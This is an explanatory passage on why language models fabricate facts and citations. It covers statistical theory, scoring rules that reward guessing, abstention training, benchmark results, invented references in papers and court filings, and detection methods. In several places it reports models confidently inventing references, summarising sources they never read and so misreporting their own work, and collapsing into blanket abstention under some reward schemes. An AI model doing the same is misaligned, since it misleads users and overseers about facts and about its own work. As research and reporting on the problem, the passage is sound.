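Training tends to make δ small, because it adjusts the model to lower the loss. If texts above the cut-off were more common in the source than in the model's output, raising all their probabilities together would lower the loss. A base model could get below the floor only by being a worse predictor.

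The minimum error rate is low wherever the data contain a pattern to learn, which is why large models seldom misspell words. It can be high for reasons other than missing knowledge. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and counted one. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two had similar training data, so they attribute the difference to the model.

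### Facts that appear once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For arbitrary facts like this, the lower bound on the error rate depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved an early form of this result for models that write without a prompt. The 2025 paper extends it to questions and to training data that include "I don't know" as an answer.

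Both versions rely on Alan Turing's estimate of how likely the next item from a source is to be new. The estimate is the number of items that have appeared only once so far, divided by the total number of items. For example, if the training data contained 100 million answers to questions about birthdays, and 20 million of them concerned people who appear only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. The source would answer those questions with a date, so a model that imitates the source would also give a date, and it would be wrong 364 times in 365.

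With s for the share of facts seen once and N for the number of training examples, the theorem says that, with at least 99% probability,

fabrication rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the example, this comes to 18.0% minus δ. The third term is a margin for chance, and it matters in small datasets. With 10,000 examples it is about 0.9, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound.

The same reasoning gives no statistical explanation for errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Base models rarely fabricate the capitals of countries. But *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that models have been notorious for inventing references, even though titles of published papers also tend to appear repeatedly, on authors' web pages and in indexes. It suggests limited model capacity as one possible cause.

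### Why later training does not remove the errors

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on such questions. Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers choose methods and models by their test scores, and that most tests count only right answers, which favours guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but it might still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contained a fabrication.

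They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to charge t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. If p is the model's chance of being right, a guess scores on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident should then abstain, because a guess would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. Under ordinary grading the same guess scores +0.6.

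| Chance of being right | Ordinary grading | t = 0.5 (costs 1) | t = 0.75 (costs 3) | t = 0.9 (costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column shows the result of applying the 3-point penalty to the published percentages.

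| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Points per 100 questions at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −201 |

The accuracy of o4-mini is two points higher than the other model's, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers and does far worse with the penalty. Neither model does well, since a program that always abstained would score zero, but neither had been told that errors would be penalized.

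Kalai and colleagues consider it essential to tell the model the scoring rule. If the penalty for errors is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make their models, and no single model can be best at every level of caution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also recommends adding the rule to the main tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test of fabrication would have little influence by comparison. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, and keeps this penalty hidden because it aims to measure how readily the products, as sold, abstain from answering.

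### Familiar names inside the model

The statistical argument covers only the text a model produces. Two studies looked inside models for what determines whether they answer or abstain, and their findings may help explain the invented references.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-name feature responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan", while the corresponding known-name feature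 responded to the correct spelling.

The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities while changing the features' strength. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

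These features were already present in the base model, which had no training in when to decline. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar arrangement and traced more of its parts. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer. The refusal came from a group of "can't answer" features that appeared to be active by default for any user question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed this default, and the model answered "basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced odd, uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

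A language model can make up an answer when the name in a question is familiar but the answer is not. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, the model responded that it could not confidently name one. When asked for a paper by the better-known Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Karpathy's name weakly activated several known-name and known-answer features, which suppressed the refusal. When the researchers reduced the activity of these features enough, the model declined to answer.

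Using a name's familiarity to decide whether to answer resembles a shortcut. It usually works because the model can usually recall facts about a familiar name, but it fails when a person's name is common in the training text and their publications are not. This would also explain an invented citation without relying on facts that appear only once in the training text.

The evidence is still limited. The Karpathy case is a single prompt, and Anthropic's researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get clear effects. They expected that strengthening the unknown-name features would be enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, but it was not. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The model they studied is now several generations old.

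### Is fabrication inevitable?

Despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* denies that fabrication is inevitable. Its theorem applies to models that imitate their source, and it assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, stress that truth in this framework means only that the source could have produced the statement. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as fabricating if it wrote a correct sum that appears nowhere in Wikipedia.

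The 2025 theorem handles sums better because a learnable pattern lowers err_iiv. But its result for facts seen once still assumes that each answer is drawn at random, independently of the others. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but birthplaces don't, because a person's name gives some indication of where they were born, so a model can beat random guessing. Other simplifications make the theorem underestimate errors, since real training text contains many errors that a model can repeat.

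Das and Srivastava also prove, under the earlier theorem's two main assumptions, that a model that generates anything new can't avoid fabrication by giving up calibration. Their result depends on "innovation", the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. The theory assumes that all the training data is true, so a model fabricates only if it innovates. If it does innovate, it almost certainly fabricates, and adding more training data can't eliminate the errors as long as the innovation continues.

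A system can avoid fabrication by saying very little. Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up answers in a fixed database, does arithmetic on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". They conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models. The example proves this in principle, but few people would want to use a system this limited. A more useful one has to answer when it is only fairly sure, so it will sometimes be wrong. Developers can therefore choose a lower rate of fabrication if they accept more unanswered questions.

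The theorem that a model free of fabrication must be badly calibrated is compatible with a remedy that needs a model whose confidence is accurate, because the two involve different senses of "calibrated". The theorem compares what a model writes with what its source writes, while the remedy compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. A model that correctly puts its chance of guessing a birthday at 1 in 365, and so abstains, is calibrated in the second sense but not in the first if its source would have given a date.

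Post-training can damage the second kind too. On a multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried their proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then leading models. They first tested a simple safeguard on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The safeguard reduced the number of wrong answers but also the number of right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

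In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), four models were told how much credit they would earn for abstaining. All four abstained more as the credit rose, but when it was 0.75 or 0.9, each scored less than it would have by always abstaining. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right at a credit of 0.75, and fewer than 90% at 0.9.

Moon examined smaller models in more detail, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%, but abstention still did not rise with the threshold. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the abstention rate (−0.8 percentage points). Without it, the rate fell by 5.5 points when it should have risen.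 One version gave inconsistent responses on as many as 40% of the questions, for instance by abstaining at a lower threshold and answering at a higher one.

Perhaps the models had no usable estimate of their own chance of being right. Moon tested this by giving them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asking whether to submit it or abstain. The models only had to compare that probability with the threshold, but they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

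Results for larger models are mixed. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained more as the confidence required to answer rose, but still abstained on 47% of questions when only 10% confidence was required. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found, by Moon's account, that abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty grew. In *I-CALM* (2026), rewarding abstention had much more effect than penalizing errors.

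A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the model's probability of "yes" into an estimated accuracy, and kept only the answers whose estimate exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never increases the number of questions answered. At a threshold of 0.5, this method beat the one-line instruction. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and used it on another, the method did worse than the instruction at 0.75, so distribution shift can undermine this remedy too.

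None of this refutes Kalai and colleagues' main claim, which is about the models developers would build if the leading tests penalised errors. The experiments show how finished models react to an instruction. Experiments that apply the penalty during training come closer to testing the claim.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

*KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy, but the model stopped abstaining entirely and fabricated often, as the argument about grading predicts. An alternative is to give 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. The model then gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *TIAR* (2026) credits three-way rewards like this with lowering fabrication in earlier work, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*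 (2026) found that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and fabrication.

But a model can also learn to abstain from everything. *KARL* traces this to a common training method that has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose that on a hard question six of eight attempts are wrong (−1 each) and two abstain (0 each). The average is −0.75, so training makes abstaining more likely. A milder penalty would not help, because the method also divides by the spread of the rewards, which puts the two abstentions equally far above average whether an error scores −1 or −0.1. Once all eight attempts abstain, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies the same kind of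 collapse.

One fix is to reward abstaining more when the question is harder. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information. It first estimates the model's chance p of answering each question correctly, then gives a reward of 1 − p for abstaining. If p is 0.3, abstaining earns 0.7, while an attempt earns 0.3 on average. If p is 0.8, an attempt earns more on average. Training also penalises the model when it starts to abstain too much or too little.

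A fixed penalty also sets a single level of caution for the model, but a medical question may call for more caution than a quiz. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty. Moon reports that these models did well at high penalties, while a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states, and reports fine control with little loss of general ability.

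Moon had less success with OLMo 3 7B. After training on examples at two thresholds, the model did not consistently follow thresholds it had not seen, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still failed the test Moon had set in advance, mainly because it too often broke the rule it was trained on.

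## How often do models make things up, and what harm has it done?

Published fabrication rates for recent models range from 4% to 97%. Researchers test different models with different questions, and they also divide the number of false answers by different totals.

### Two ways to compute a rate

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines the other 10. It gives false answers to 30% of all the questions, and to 75% of the 40 it doesn't answer correctly. Both rates are in use. The first measures how often a user receives a false answer, and the second measures how often the model gives a false answer rather than declining when it doesn't give the right one.

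The second rate can get worse when a model gets better:

| Change to the model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of those not answered correctly | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 75% | 30 |
| Learns the answers to the 10 it declined | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 100% | 40 |
| Declines 20 that it used to get wrong | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 25% | 50 |

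In the second row, the model answers more questions correctly and makes the same number of errors as in the first, but its rate rises from 75% to 100% because it no longer abstains.

### AA-Omniscience

The best-known use of the second rate comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models answer without web search, and another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The company then calculates

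hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

It also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. That is the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the confidence threshold set at 50%.

On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It made few errors largely because it often declined to answer.

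Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, with a net score of 46. The other figures in this table follow from the published ones, with some rounding:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Wrong, out of those not answered correctly | 11% | 69% |
| Points per 100 questions if errors cost nothing | 59 | 68 |
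| Points if an error costs 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Points if an error costs 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many false ones. Someone who checks every answer anyway would do better with Fable 5.1, while someone who can't check would do much better with Carbon.

Models have improved a lot on this test. When it launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 17%. A new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but easier questions cannot explain the rise in net scores.

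The results also count towards the company's overall ranking of models, with accuracy on these questions making up 10% of the score and the hallucination rate 5%. Kalai and colleagues had wanted the main tests to include this kind of penalty. Oddly, though, this one can lower a model's score when the model learns more answers. The fictional model above would earn 7.25 points towards its ranking (6 for accuracy and 1.25 for its abstentions), and only 7 after learning ten more answers.

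### Long answers with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested answers longer than a short fact, using 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The model under test was instructed to cite a source for every factual claim.

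For law, research and medicine, the researchers sampled 100 conversations per subject and up to five claims from each answer. An automated judge searched the web for each cited source and read its full text where it could. A claim failed if the source did not exist, did not match the citation or did not support what the model had written. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, to support the statement that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

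For programming, the judge looked for invented software packages, functions and settings, and failed the whole answer if it found one. The average therefore mixes two units, claims and answers. These are the failure rates, rounded to whole percentages:

| Model | Average | Law | Programming | Research | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85% | 77% | 71% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76% | 64% | 55% | 93% | 93% |
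| GPT-5 | 72% | 53% | 50% | 91% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 67% | 63% | 93% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 52% | 37% | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 45% | 26% | 84% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30% | 33% | 29% | 30% | 29% |

The larger models in each family did better, but size helped much more in law and programming than in research and medicine. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

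The rates look alarming next to those from AA-Omniscience, partly because under this definition a true statement fails if the cited source doesn't contain it. Some of the failures are therefore bad citations rather than falsehoods. The questions are also weighted towards details that rarely appear in training text. The judge makes mistakes too. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the reference was right, but only 87.9% about whether the source supported the claim.

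Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared in later answers. The failure rate rose over the conversation in the subjects that required citations but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower. Letting a model reason before answering reduced failures, but more reasoning did not always reduce them further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot.

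In a separate set of 350 short questions, models usually declined to answer when the artwork or paper in the question did not exist, and guessed more often when it was real but obscure. This fits the finding that a half-familiar name can keep a model from declining.

### What web search fixes

Web search halved the average failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately:

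| Model | Bad reference: no search | Bad reference: search | Unsupported content: no search | Unsupported content: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references for both models, but less than a third of GPT-5.2's unsupported content and about two-thirds of Opus 4.5's. A model can confirm that a paper exists by searching for its title, but it has to read the text to check what the paper found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from the links. Opus 4.5 may have done better partly because it cited encyclopaedias more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. However, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search in programming, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it in law.

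When a model confidently summarizes a paper it hasn't read, it fabricates part of the record of its own work as well as the paper's content, because a citation implies that the model consulted the source. The chest X-ray reports that made comparisons with scans the model never had are a plainer example. Such errors are harmful when an agent delivers finished work and the user has only the agent's account of how it did the work. Artificial Analysis now runs a test in which agents draft legal documents, and a document with a material fabrication gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement.

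### Invented references in science

Tests measure what models produce, and people may catch the errors before they do any damage. To find out how many get through, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. References suit this purpose because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. The researchers checked only titles, in four steps:

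1. They searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model picked out entries that were probably not academic works, such as items from the media. Excluding these left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if it had a clear match there or if several papers had cited the same title.

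Some real references still fail all four steps, because of garbled formatting or because no catalogue lists them, so the researchers used the years before language models came into wide use as a baseline. The unmatched rate held fairly steady until late 2022 and then climbed, and they attribute only the excess to language models. If 1% of references had failed to match before 2023 and 1.4% failed now, for instance, they would attribute 0.4% of references to language models. The method estimates how many references in each collection of papers are fake, but it can't identify which ones.

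| Collection | Papers | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles, 10% sample) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

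Extending the trend to the end of the year gives 146,932 invented references for 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, whose articles have been peer reviewed.

Two results suggest that language models contributed to the increase after 2022, though it could have other causes. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. The true number may well be higher than the estimate, because the audit misses two kinds of error. It doesn't catch a real paper cited for something it never said, which was the more common failure in HalluHard. It also misses an invented title once several authors have copied it, because the fourth step accepts it.

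These percentages are far below those from experiments in which researchers asked models for references. Zhao and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references were invented. But the experiments divide by the references a model supplied, while the audit divides by every reference in a paper, including those its authors found or checked themselves. Newer models rarely invent references in such experiments, but the rate in the audit was still rising when its data ended in 2025.

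The fakes are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The authors involved tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers.

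Quality checks caught only a minority of the errors. By August 2025, 2.2% of references in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references passed moderation, which is not designed to check reference lists. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of those references.

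Invented references harm more than the readers who look for them. The real scientists named in them have, on average, 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references, so the errors give undeserved credit to people who are already prominent. Invented titles also now appear in Google Scholar, where other authors may take them for real, and future models may train on the papers that cite them.

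### Invented cases in court

Court records show harm to particular people. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material fabricated by an AI system, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

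Of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some entries record only a warning from the court, not a punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases.

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, or how many invented cases go unnoticed, so the database cannot show how often a filing contains one. Its total is also a poor guide to recent trends, because it can only grow. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

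The best-known early case is Mata v. Avianca, from 2023. Two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Penalties have since become much heavier. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which the court found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After the court demanded an explanation, he filed two more documents, each with another false citation. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59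 in fees and costs.

The Ohio Supreme Court went further in November 2026 and suspended another lawyer indefinitely, according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026). She had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland and made false statements to a judge about where they came from. The court also faulted her for misrepresenting real cases, an error that a search for the case names would not have caught.

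Fabrications in court have included testimony as well as citations. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented police testimony, and the state's highest court fined the lawyer who had used it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

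## How can a fabrication be detected?

A search would expose many invented citations, but nobody can look up every statement that language models write. Automatic detectors compare several answers to the same question, examine the model's internal activations, or check outside sources.

### Repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a score called **semantic entropy**, which measures how widely a model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. The calculation has three steps:

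1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in their main tests), with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Take the share p of the answers in each group, and compute

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

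Suppose a model is asked ten times what year a bridge opened. It answers 1932 seven times, 1923 twice and 1931 once. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten answers are 1932, they form a single group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0. A system can withhold or flag an answer when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

The grouping matters because a model can express one answer in many ways. If the ten answers all gave 1932 in different words, counting each wording separately would produce an entropy of 2.30, the same as for ten different years. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The grouping can also be wrong. In one case it separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave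 only the year, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation.

For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. They had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, asked GPT-4 those questions, and averaged the entropy of its answers across the questions for each claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

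Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers repeat it and the entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten were correct. Drawing more samples does not help, because the score measures only whether the answers agree.

Kim and colleagues retested 14 published detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B to see how well they catch persistent errors. They varied the wording of each question, the instructions and the sampling settings, and counted an error as persistent if the model never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt. Persistent errors made up 36% of the questions the models got wrong, but only 4% once an added instruction allowed the reply "I don't know". Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50.4% of that remaining 4%, compared with 35.9% of the errors that some variation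 could correct.

Persistent errors were therefore the hardest to detect, but the detectors missed about ten times as many correctable errors, because those made up 64% of the wrong answers.

The detectors also gave their highest scores to questions on which the model expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues count this as a fault because admitting doubt isn't fabrication. But their label covers any question on which the model expressed doubt under at least one variation. The model's original answer may have been confidently wrong, in which case the high score was correct.

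### Probes that run while the model writes

Among the uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues tested, those that read internal activations were best at detecting persistent errors. A probe also needs only one answer instead of ten. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score each word, or piece of a word, as the model produces it:

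1. The model answers thousands of requests for detailed facts, including biographies, citations and legal cases.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picks out names, dates, citations and similar items in the answers and labels each one as supported or not.
3. The probe learns to predict those labels from the activations in one of the model's last layers.

For each piece of text, the probe computes

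p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, so each name or date takes the highest score of any of its pieces. The calculation adds almost no time. A program can highlight suspicious items as they appear, or stop the answer when a score gets too high.

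A stronger version also trains adapters, which are small weights added inside the model. Adapters can change what the model writes, but a penalty during training keeps the change small. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, and the last column shows how many errors the stronger version caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe with adapters | Errors caught |
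|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Medical answers (not in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes did as well on medical questions as on the subjects they were trained on. They also worked on mathematics, where the errors are not invented names, so they had learned to detect more than the kind of error labelled in their training data. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, though, the simple probe did no better than semantic entropy on mathematics. Changing the format reduced performance more than changing the subject. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

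A probe attached to one model could also detect fabrications in text written by another model, though its score usually fell by 0.02 to 0.04. Much of what it detects must therefore be present in the text itself, not only in the activations of the model that wrote it. The model reading the text may also process an invented name as unfamiliar, as with the familiar-name features described earlier.

Probes are less suited to false statements that connect real things, such as a real paper and a result it never reported, because there is no invented name to find. Probes were also too inaccurate to control a model's answers well. When Obeso and colleagues used them to make models abstain on SimpleQA, reducing fabrication meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method isn't ready for high-stakes use.

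### Checking claims against sources

Outside evidence can expose a mistake even if the model repeats it every time. Systems such as FActScore and SAFE split a text into separate claims, search for evidence on each, and judge whether the evidence supports it. Suppose a model writes, "Lund's 2019 trial gave the drug to 300 patients, and it halved their risk of stroke." A checker might extract four claims: Lund ran a trial of the drug, the trial took place in 2019, it had 300 patients, and the drug halved their risk of stroke. The checker has to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the drug's name.

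A checker's result depends on how it divides the text. If a sentence makes four claims and only the last is false, it is 75% correct when split into those claims and wrong when treated as one. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of detection methods and their tests, therefore warns against comparing scores from systems that divide text differently.

Suppose the model also cites a paper by Lund. As in HalluHard, the paper may exist but not support the sentence. The real trial might have found a 5% reduction, or tested another drug. The citation would then pass a title check like the one Zhao and colleagues used, but fail a check of the paper's content.

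A supported claim may still be false, because the source may be wrong. Some tests use finer labels than "supported" and "unsupported". FactCheckBench, for instance, records whether the evidence fully supports a claim, partly supports it, refutes it or is irrelevant.

Claim checking is slow, since a single sentence can contain dozens of claims that each need several searches. It also makes mistakes. The labelling system that Obeso and colleagues built for their probes works similarly but checks names and dates instead of whole claims. When they tested it on Wikipedia passages in which they had planted errors, it found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the items they had left unchanged. The researchers used labels of this quality both to train and to evaluate the probes, so the AUROC figures in the table are also uncertain.

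### How the methods compare

Developers usually test a new detector on their own choice of models and questions. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, instead ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four open models. The 17 datasets covered trivia, summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools, and GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were wrong. None of the detectors looked anything up. These are average AUROC scores for six of them:

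| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Similar wording across repeated answers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
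| MIND (probe) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

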